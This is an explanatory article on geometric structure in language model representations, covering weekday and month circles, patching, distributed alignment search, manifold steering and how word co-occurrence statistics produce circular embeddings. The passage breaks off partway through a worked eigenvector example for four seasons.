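# Geometric structure in language model representations: where it comes from and what it causes

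## What lies between a neuron and a circuit, and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each word into a long list of numbers, and when researchers plot these lists for a family of related words, the points often fall into an orderly shape. Weekdays and months form loops, years form a curve, and places form something like a map. The study of these shapes is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from the computations inside it. The shapes are intermediate in scale between a neuron, one of the network's smallest units, and a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a task.

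### From text to activations

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this produces more than a tally of which words tend to follow which. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in any of hundreds of languages, and a model that maps all of these to one internal state can predict the next words better than a model that handles each phrase separately.

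Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network with a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that many of these studies use). Every layer then adds to that vector twice:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms each position by itself. Both steps only add to a position's vector, so at any depth the vector equals its starting value plus everything the layers so far have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a shared channel that every layer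 reads from and adds to, and most later work describes it the same way. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token.

Neurons are part of the MLP. In its basic form, the MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately (the simplest one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer.

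### Features, directions and superposition

A neuron that responded only to the colour blue would be easy to interpret, but few neurons are so specific. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203. Poor explanations may account for some of that failure, but many neurons clearly respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

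Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents in its activations, even if no single neuron corresponds to them. Beckmann and Queloz use the best-known example, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, to explain what evidence is needed to identify a feature. The candidate feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which rules out a general "bridge" or "landmark" feature. When Anthropic's researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in every conversation, even as its answer to which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

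In that case the feature was a direction, a straight line through activation space along which the feature varies in strength. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. In its strong version, every concept has its own direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here each φ is a feature's direction and each α is that feature's strength for the current input. We estimate this strength with the dot product φᵀh, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The weak version of the hypothesis is only that some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. The days of the week are a simple reason to doubt that it is universal. If they are placed in order along a single line, Monday and Sunday are the farthest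 apart. A representation in which they are neighbours has to bend back on itself, which requires at least two directions.

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, with directions that overlap slightly. They trained very small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the networks stored more than two, because overlapping features seldom appeared together and a nonlinear step could filter out most of the interference.

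Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because if a model has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

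If activations are sums of a few directions from a large stock, a second network may be able to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most entries to zero. What remains for any one token is a handful of active entries, each with its own direction in the decoder. The method builds the linear picture in from the start, and researchers dispute how well it copes with concepts that lie on curves.

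### Representation and computation

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs (or features), and its edges show how information flows between them. In a much-studied example, two attention heads in different layers work together to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the prompt.

A diagram of this kind can show that one component passes a number to another without showing how the number is represented. The representation affects which procedures will work. Fourteen can be written as 14, as XIV or, in binary, as 1110, and the column addition that children learn works on 14 and 1110 but not on XIV. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay by Atticus Geiger and others at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a comparison with programming. Programs have data structures,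 such as stacks and lookup tables, and operators, such as push, pop, read and write, that turn old data structures into new ones. The essay treats geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks and argues that nobody can fully understand the operators without them. The comparison is a good one, but a program uses the data types its programmer declares, while a model may or may not compute with a shape that a researcher finds by analysis.

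Some mechanisms involve both representational structure and a circuit. *Talking Heads* found that early layers of two language models pass information to later layers by writing into small subspaces of the residual stream, which the later layers read. A subspace is the part of activation space that a few directions span. One such subspace, in GPT-2, has three dimensions, and movement through it indexes items by position. The attention heads that write to and read from this subspace belong to a circuit, and the layout of positions within it is representational structure.

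### Population codes and manifolds

Neuroscientists have worked with the same division for decades. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes two approaches. In one, researchers look for circuit elements with specific functions and emphasize the wiring between neurons. In the other, they look for low-dimensional patterns in the activity of whole populations.

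The second approach grew out of population codes, in which many neurons jointly encode a quantity that no single neuron determines. The classic example comes from the motor cortex of primates, where each neuron has a preferred direction of arm movement. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Georgopoulos and co-workers. If each neuron is represented by an arrow in its preferred direction, scaled by its activity, the sum of the arrows predicts where the arm will go. The medicinal leech has a smaller population code, in which four pressure-sensitive cells in each body segment divide up the animal's circumference. From the cells' spike counts alone, researchers could locate a touch to within about 3% of the full circle. The leech's own bending response was less exact, at 8%.

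Four idealised neurons are enough to show the geometry. Suppose they prefer right, up, left and down, and that for a movement at angle θ each has activity 1 + cos(θ − its preferred angle). At θ = 60° the activities are 1.5, 1.87, 0.5 and 0.13. Right minus left is 1, up minus down is about 1.73, and an arrow with those coordinates points at 60°. The "right" neuron alone cannot identify the angle, because its activity is also 1.5 at 300°.

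Now let θ run through a full turn. The four activities trace a closed path through a four-dimensional space:

(1, 1, 1, 1) + cos θ · (1, 0, −1, 0) + sin θ · (0, 1, 0, −1)

This path is a circle. It lies in a plane because the formula has only two directions besides the fixed starting point, and one number, the angle, specifies any point on it. A circle is an example of a manifold, a continuous set of points such as a curve or a smooth surface. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish two ways of counting a manifold's dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can specify a point on the manifold, which is one here. The embedding dimension is the number of independent directions the manifold occupies, which is two here, although the surrounding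 space has four dimensions.

The intrinsic and embedding dimensions can differ by much more than they do for a flat circle. Jazayeri and Ostojic discuss recordings from mouse neurons that track which way the animal's head is facing. The population activity formed a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of one, but the ring was bent and twisted through many more dimensions. They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population encodes, and that the embedding dimension reflects how other circuits process it.

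Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, measures the embedding dimension. It cannot by itself distinguish a circle from a filled disc, since both lie in a plane. Language adds another difficulty because a head can face any direction, but there are only seven weekdays. A researcher who describes a weekday manifold has seven average positions and has drawn the curve between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) does this with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through all seven averages. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything in the model corresponds to the parts of the curve between the days.

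### Probes, ablation and patching

The simplest test reads a model's activations without changing them. A researcher trains a probe, a simple model that is often just a weighted sum, to predict some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Similarly, the leech's four spike counts contain the location of the touch, but it takes further work to show that the animal's motor neurons extract it the way the researchers did. For this reason, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classes probing as correlational and contrasts it with methods that intervene on the model.

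In an intervention, researchers change part of an activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run. Mueller and colleagues express the comparison as an indirect effect, which is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct answer, when the chosen part has its natural value, minus the same measure when that part has a substitute value. The test is called ablation if the substitute is zero or an average over many inputs, and patching if it is the value from another input.

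Ablation can be applied to a whole layer, to single neurons, or to a subspace. To ablate a subspace, let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. For an activation h, Rᵀh gives its coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying by R maps them back to the full space. Zero ablation computes h − RRᵀh. For example, if h is (3, 5) and the subspace is the first axis, the result is (0, 5). Mean ablation replaces the first coordinate with its average instead, so if the average activation is (4, 2), the result is (4, 5). If the model's performance collapses after an ablation, the model was relying on something in that subspace, but the collapse reveals little about what it was, because many kinds of damage can have the same effect.

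Patching is more specific, since it predicts a particular new answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use a formula that, with h_o for the activation from the original prompt and H for the activation from the other prompt, reads

h = h_o + R(RᵀH − Rᵀh_o)

Let h_o = (3, 5) and H = (7, 1), and let R again be the first axis. Within the subspace, the coordinate of H is 7 and that of h_o is 3. R turns their difference, 4, into the vector (4, 0), and adding this to h_o gives (7, 5). The first coordinate now comes from the other prompt, and the second is unchanged.

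In a real experiment, the original prompt might ask for the month two months after April, and the other prompt for the month six months after October. If the subspace holds only the starting month, the patched model should answer December, two months after October. December is not the answer to either prompt, so the model is unlikely to produce it by accident.

The effect of the patch depends on R. Take the same two activations, (3, 5) and (7, 1). If R is the diagonal that runs equally along both axes, the patch changes nothing, because the entries of each activation add up to 8 and the two therefore have the same coordinate on R. If R is the other diagonal, the patch replaces (3, 5) with (7, 1).

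### Distributed alignment search

Earlier patching studies mostly swapped neurons or groups of neurons, assuming that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. The network computes "p and q" correctly in every case. It takes two inputs, 1 for true and 0 for false, rotates the point they define by 20 degrees, and outputs "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. When p is false and q is true, replacing the first of these hidden numbers with its value from a run in which both are true should flip the output to "true" if that number encodes p. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". The output does flip if the hidden point is first rotated back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate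 is replaced with its value from the other run, and the result is rotated forward again, because the network's variable for p is spread over both hidden units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by training. It runs as follows:

1. The researchers write down a causal model, a small explicit program that the network may be implementing, with named variables in the middle. For the calendar questions these could be the starting month and the number of months to add.
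2. They pick a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k for the subspace.
3. For many pairs of inputs, they use the program to work out what the answer would be if one variable took its value from the second input.
4. They patch the network within the subspace R, compare its output with the program's answer, and let gradient descent adjust R to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.

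The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such swaps for which the network's output agrees with the program's. It depends on k. Feucht and colleagues tried every k from one to eight dimensions for months and weekdays and found that eight usually worked best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training sets k as well.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, (w = x) = (y = z). DAS found subspaces for the two inner equalities with an IIA of 100%. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%.

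Their other experiment shows how a high score can mislead. They took BERT, an early language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace that seemed to encode the relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". IIA was again 100%. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for the identity of the first word and one for the identity of the second, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check failed to break down the relation in the equality network, so that network had already computed the relation.

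Distributed alignment search (DAS) is flexible enough that it can also score well on a network that hasn't learned the task. In networks with random weights that performed at chance, DAS still raised interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. An IIA score is therefore more informative when compared with the score from a random network.

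### Steering

Patching copies a value that occurred in another run. In steering, the researcher moves an activation to a chosen point and observes how the output changes. The common linear method is to average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of inputs, take the difference v between the averages, and add a multiple of it to the activation h, giving h + αv.

For a concept on a curve, the researcher can move along the curve instead. In *Spokes, not a Ring* the rule for a prompt about day s is

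x = a + σ(u) − c_s

where a is the original activation, c_s is the average activation for day s, and σ(u) is the point at position u on the closed curve through the seven days. Subtracting c_s and adding σ(u) shifts the day and keeps whatever else was particular to the prompt. When u falls exactly on another day, this is the same as adding the difference between two averages. The curved and the linear method part ways only in between.

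Goodfire compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line, using a small model that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. Steering along this curve moved the car smoothly over the hills. Steering in a straight line between the activations for two positions produced garbled frames, and sometimes the car jumped to a spot whose activation happened to lie on the line. This test was unusually clean because it had a single known variable and a simulator to check against. Interventions in language models can also create activations that the model would never produce unaided, which is the problem studied in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

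### What to ask of each shape

Three questions apply to every reported structure: what shape is it, how does changing it affect the model's output, and which regularity in the training text or the prompt does it reflect?

Whether a shape exists, what it causes and where it comes from are separate questions. Feucht and colleagues recovered a circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B, but their interventions indicate that the model does month arithmetic by other means. Goodfire attributes the circle to neighbouring months tending to appear in similar contexts in writing. This explanation is plausible, but a resemblance noticed after the fact is weak support for it. The case is much stronger if the shape can be derived from word counts in advance, or if changing the text or the prompt changes the shape.

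## Weekdays and months arranged in a circle

The circle of weekdays became a standard test case after *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found it in several models and changed the models' answers by moving activations around it. Later work found a matching circle in the output probabilities, and researchers now disagree about whether points between the days mean anything.

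### Features that need more than one direction

A circle lies in a plane, but so do any two unrelated one-dimensional features. To tell these cases apart, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
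- a and b are never active together. Their example is a model that gives each breed of dog its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal coordinate is 1, and 1 or −1 when the horizontal coordinate is 0, so the coordinates depend on each other. Both are also nonzero everywhere except at four points. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because a rotated circle is the same circle.

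Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across many rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate helps to predict the other. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow straight band across the plane. A feature that needs two dimensions should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

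### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for circles in the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Two directions can span the plane of a circle, but both would then have to be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. When the researchers trained an autoencoder with ten directions on points from one artificial circle, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active for each point. A circle in a language model should therefore appear in the dictionary as a cluster of directions at small angles to one another. The researchers grouped the directions by angle, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting clouds of points.

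About 25,000 directions in layer 7 of GPT-2 were sorted into 1,000 clusters. One cluster contained the weekdays, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles of weekdays and months. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday on the weekday circle, and "winter" fell between December and January on the month circle.

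The researchers looked through roughly 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B and found no other features that were both interesting and clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most of them have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them.

### Changing the day on the circle

Both scores measure only how the points are arranged, so the next step was to intervene. The prompts were 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

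For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the intervention on weekdays worked as follows:

1. Take the activations at the token that names the day, reduce them to their first five principal components, and fit a linear map that sends day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). With Monday as day 0, Thursday is day 3 and its point is (−0.90, 0.43).
2. Run a prompt about Monday, but put the point for Thursday into the plane of the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.
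3. Compare the logits of the old and new answers. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

This is a stricter test than ordinary patching, because nothing comes from a real prompt about Thursday except the label "Thursday", and the averaging removes any other trace of the original day. If the answer changes to match the new day, two coordinates were enough to specify the starting day for the later layers. In the early layers of both models, the effect was almost as large as when the whole activation was replaced with one from a prompt about the other day, and usually larger than when all five principal components were replaced. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

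Engels and colleagues fitted that circle to the task using the correct labels, which makes success easier. They therefore repeated the test in Mistral 7B with the plane the autoencoder had found. At layer 8, the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one averaged −2.58 with the task-fitted plane and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane, so the new answer had the higher logit on average in both cases. When they used the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the task-fitted plane no longer worked (0.03), but the autoencoder's plane did (−2.32). This suggests the autoencoder had found something more stable than a pattern in 49 prompts.

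These experiments are good evidence that the models read the starting day from its angle on the circle. They don't show how a model gets from the starting day to the answer, and the month experiments by Feucht and colleagues suggest that the method isn't a simple rotation.

### A second circle in the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied how a model represents the answer rather than the starting day. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both went into the Wednesday average. They then drew a smooth closed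 curve through the seven averages.

They drew a similar curve for the model's outputs. For each question they recorded eight probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other tokens together, and averaged them by answer. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

Here √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities in p. The distance is 0 if p and q are identical, and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

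Taking square roots gives small probabilities more influence, which matters when a model is nearly certain of its answer. Suppose a model gives 98% to the correct day and 1% to each of the two neighbouring days. The Hellinger distance between its outputs is then 0.90 for Monday and Tuesday, 0.995 for Monday and Wednesday, and 1 for Monday and Thursday. The circular order comes entirely from the small probabilities on neighbouring days. If the model gave 100% to the correct day each time, all these distances would be 1 and there would be no circle.

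Llama's outputs had this pattern, and the seven average outputs formed a loop in calendar order. Months formed a loop too. Letters and ages, which have a beginning and an end, formed open curves in both the activations and the outputs. The questions for these two concepts were about which letter comes one or two places after another, and how old someone is if they are some number of years older than Alice.

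Wurgaft and colleagues compared the activation curve with the output curve by measuring the distance between pairs of points along each. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When they replaced distance along the activation curve with straight-line distance, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

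The correlations of 0.999 are weak evidence that the two curves have the same shape. Both curves pass through the ages in the same order, so the distance from 20 to 50 along either curve is the sum of 30 one-year steps. Two such sums will agree closely whenever the steps are fairly even, however the curves bend. The correlations for straight-line distances are low partly because of how distance is measured. In the example above, the straight-line Hellinger distance hardly grows once two days are more than one step apart, while distance along the curve keeps growing. Straight-line distances between activations may level off in the same way, and the researchers compared them only with distances along the output curve. The correlations show that the two spaces share an order, but steering is a better test of whether the curve matters.

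### From Monday to Friday by two routes

To steer from Monday to Friday, the researchers start at the average activation for Monday, h₀, and end at the one for Friday, h₁. The straight route is

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. The curved route applies the same formula to positions along the curve. If Monday is at position 0 and Friday at position 4, then t = 0.25 gives position 1, which is Tuesday, and t = 0.5 gives Wednesday. The researchers stop at 50 points on each route, insert that activation into the model, and record the output probabilities.

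Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* demonstrates this example. Steering along the curve moves the probability from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. The straight route cuts through the inside of the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the route's halfway point would be only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, far from the usual activation for any day. On this route the output becomes noisy, and some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't weekdays. In tests by Wurgaft and colleagues, straight steering often made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation".

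The researchers measured how unusual the outputs along a route are with a quantity they call energy. At each of the 50 stops they find the point q on the output curve that is closest to the model's output p, and compute the Bhattacharyya distance:

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The sum in brackets is the overlap between the two distributions. If the distributions are identical, the overlap is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance grows as the overlap shrinks. The energy is the total over all 50 stops. A low energy means the outputs stayed close to those the model produces without intervention.

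For weekdays, the energy was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, the straight line's energy was on average 2.8 times the curve's, but the absolute gap varied a lot between tasks. Spread over 50 stops, the weekday energies correspond to a typical overlap of about 99% on the curve and 98% on the straight line, so even the straight line's outputs were mostly close to normal ones. For ages, the same calculation gives about 90% and 76%.

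Steering along the curve also replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation. This should make little difference for weekdays, because activations from 49 prompts vary in at most 48 independent directions, which 64 components can fully capture. For ages, with 909 prompts, some of the curved method's advantage could come from keeping the rest of the activation rather than from the shape of the route.

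The researcher also has to label the answers and decide whether the curve's ends should join. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoided both steps in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, using the same four tasks and the same layer. They trained a small network to place activations close together when those activations lead to similar outputs, then used the learned distances to choose routes. These routes had lower energy than those from existing methods for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but higher energy for letters and ages. The network had an advantage because it was trained on output distances, which are closely related to the score. Still, the result shows that a curve through the averages isn't always the route that best preserves normal outputs.

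### From the output back to the activations

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the activation curve matters only because researchers chose to steer along it. If so, a search that ignores the curve should find other routes. They picked 20 points along the output curve between two answers and had an optimiser search for a path through activation space that would produce those outputs in order. The optimiser started from the straight line and was rewarded only for matching the outputs, not for following the activation curve.

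The optimised paths bent towards the curve anyway. The researchers scored them with R², which is 1 if every point of a path lies on the curve and falls as the points move away from it. For weekdays, the optimised paths scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along a straight line | R² of optimised path | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
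| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is the most persuasive of the three tests. The optimiser could move in 32 dimensions, and many different activations can produce the same few probabilities, so its path could have been far from the curve. However, the score somewhat overstates how closely the paths follow the curve, because it measures only the directions in which the curve extends and ignores deviations in other directions. In the test on ages, the optimised paths followed the curve only loosely.

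### How much does layer 28 prove?

Activations and outputs should agree to some extent in this experiment because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the model turns the last token's activation into a prediction. Two activations that lead to similar predictions are likely to be similar at that layer, whatever the question was about. Wurgaft and colleagues write that they chose a late layer so that the geometry would be "fully computed", and they report no results from earlier layers for these four tasks.

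Haim and McNamee (2026) provide evidence for this worry in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and two other models at every layer while the models answered questions about months, weekdays and clock times. Steering at the token that named the starting month was effective in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and steering at the last token was effective in the last third. They also ran ordinary Wikipedia sentences through the models and found that, in late layers, the angle between two activations reflects how similar the predicted next tokens are. A match between activation distances and output distances at layer 28 would therefore be expected in these models even for a concept with no interesting shape.

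*Spokes, not a Ring* tested the objection with the weekday prompts from the steering experiments. At the last token, steering towards a chosen day never worked before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. A test in early layers therefore has to use the token that names the starting day, where steering worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14. When *Spokes, not a Ring* moved that token's activation around the curve at a steady pace in layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The same movement at the last token in layer 28 produced the smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues had reported.

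The study also measured how strongly a tiny push along the curve at layer 2 affects the activations at layer 28. On these prompts, a push between two days had 3.56 times as large an effect as a push at a day itself. With ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", the ratio was 3.71 in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.68 in Mistral 7B and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. A weaker version of this pattern remained after the researchers removed the weekday tokens from the output, so having separate words for the seven days explains only part of it.

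The smooth transitions at layer 28 therefore provide little evidence about how the model represents days in earlier layers. Near the output, a mixture of the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday turns fairly directly into a mixture of the two predictions. When the mixture is made many layers earlier, the layers that follow push it towards one day or the other. The experiments by Engels and colleagues avoid this problem because they changed the starting day in early layers, but their interventions targeted the seven days, not the points between them.

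### The gaps between the days

If the circle represents continuous time, late on Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral 7B. The activation for "very early on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between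 early and late times, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean "either Monday or Tuesday". That would fit the smooth steering results, in which the probability splits between two neighbouring days. The study tested this by reading the layer 28 activations at the final full stop of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days instead of moving around towards the other. When the two days were equally likely, the activations' average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than in sentences that committed to one day.

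An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues on the larger Llama 3.1 70B also separates uncertainty from position on the circle. They made the weekday questions harder by adding up to 20 days, and grouped the activations by the number of days added. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles resembled a curved cylinder. For the three groups with the smallest numbers, steering around the circle took the answers through the week in order, but the answers became less certain from one circle to the next.

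## How word statistics in training text produce circles, curves and maps

The circle of months can be derived from counts of which words appear near each other in Wikipedia. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation and extends it to the curve of years and the map-like layout of places. The proofs are about word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models because each word has one fixed vector regardless of context, but the same shapes appear in both.

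### From word counts to vectors

Word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which dates from 2013, learn only from co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency of the pair i and j. If the two words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The theory uses the normalised difference

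M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M_ij is 0 for a pair that appears together as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. For a pair that appears together twice as often as chance predicts, it is 1/1.5, or 0.67, which is close to the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69). In general, M_ij is close to log(P_ij / P_i P_j), which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training word2vec approximately amounts to finding word vectors whose dot products match M, so that w_i · w_j ≈ M_ij. The vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't match every entry, and the best compromise uses the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector v is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. The first coordinate of word i is √λ₁ times the i-th entry of the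 eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The second coordinate uses the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on. The shape of the embeddings can therefore be predicted from the eigenvectors of M before training.

### Four seasons on a circle

For most groups of words, finding the eigenvectors takes a computer. Months are easier because their co-occurrence depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February appear together about as often as November and December do. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

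We can do this calculation by hand if we use four seasons instead of twelve months. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. These invented values correspond to the words appearing together 3, 1.5 and 1.1 times as often as they would by chance.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
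| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this property is circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the year. The reason is that multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix adds up shifted copies of the wave. Shifts to the left and right have equal weight here, so the sum is the original wave, only larger or smaller. For n words with value C(d) at distance d, a wave with k cycles has the eigenvalue

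λ_k = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/n) + C(2) cos(4πk/n) + …

with one term for each of the n words. The seasons have four eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), which is constant: 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9
- (1, 0, −1, 0), a cosine with one cycle: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- (0, 1, 0, −1), a sine with one cycle: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- (1, −1, 1, −1), a wave with two cycles: 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3

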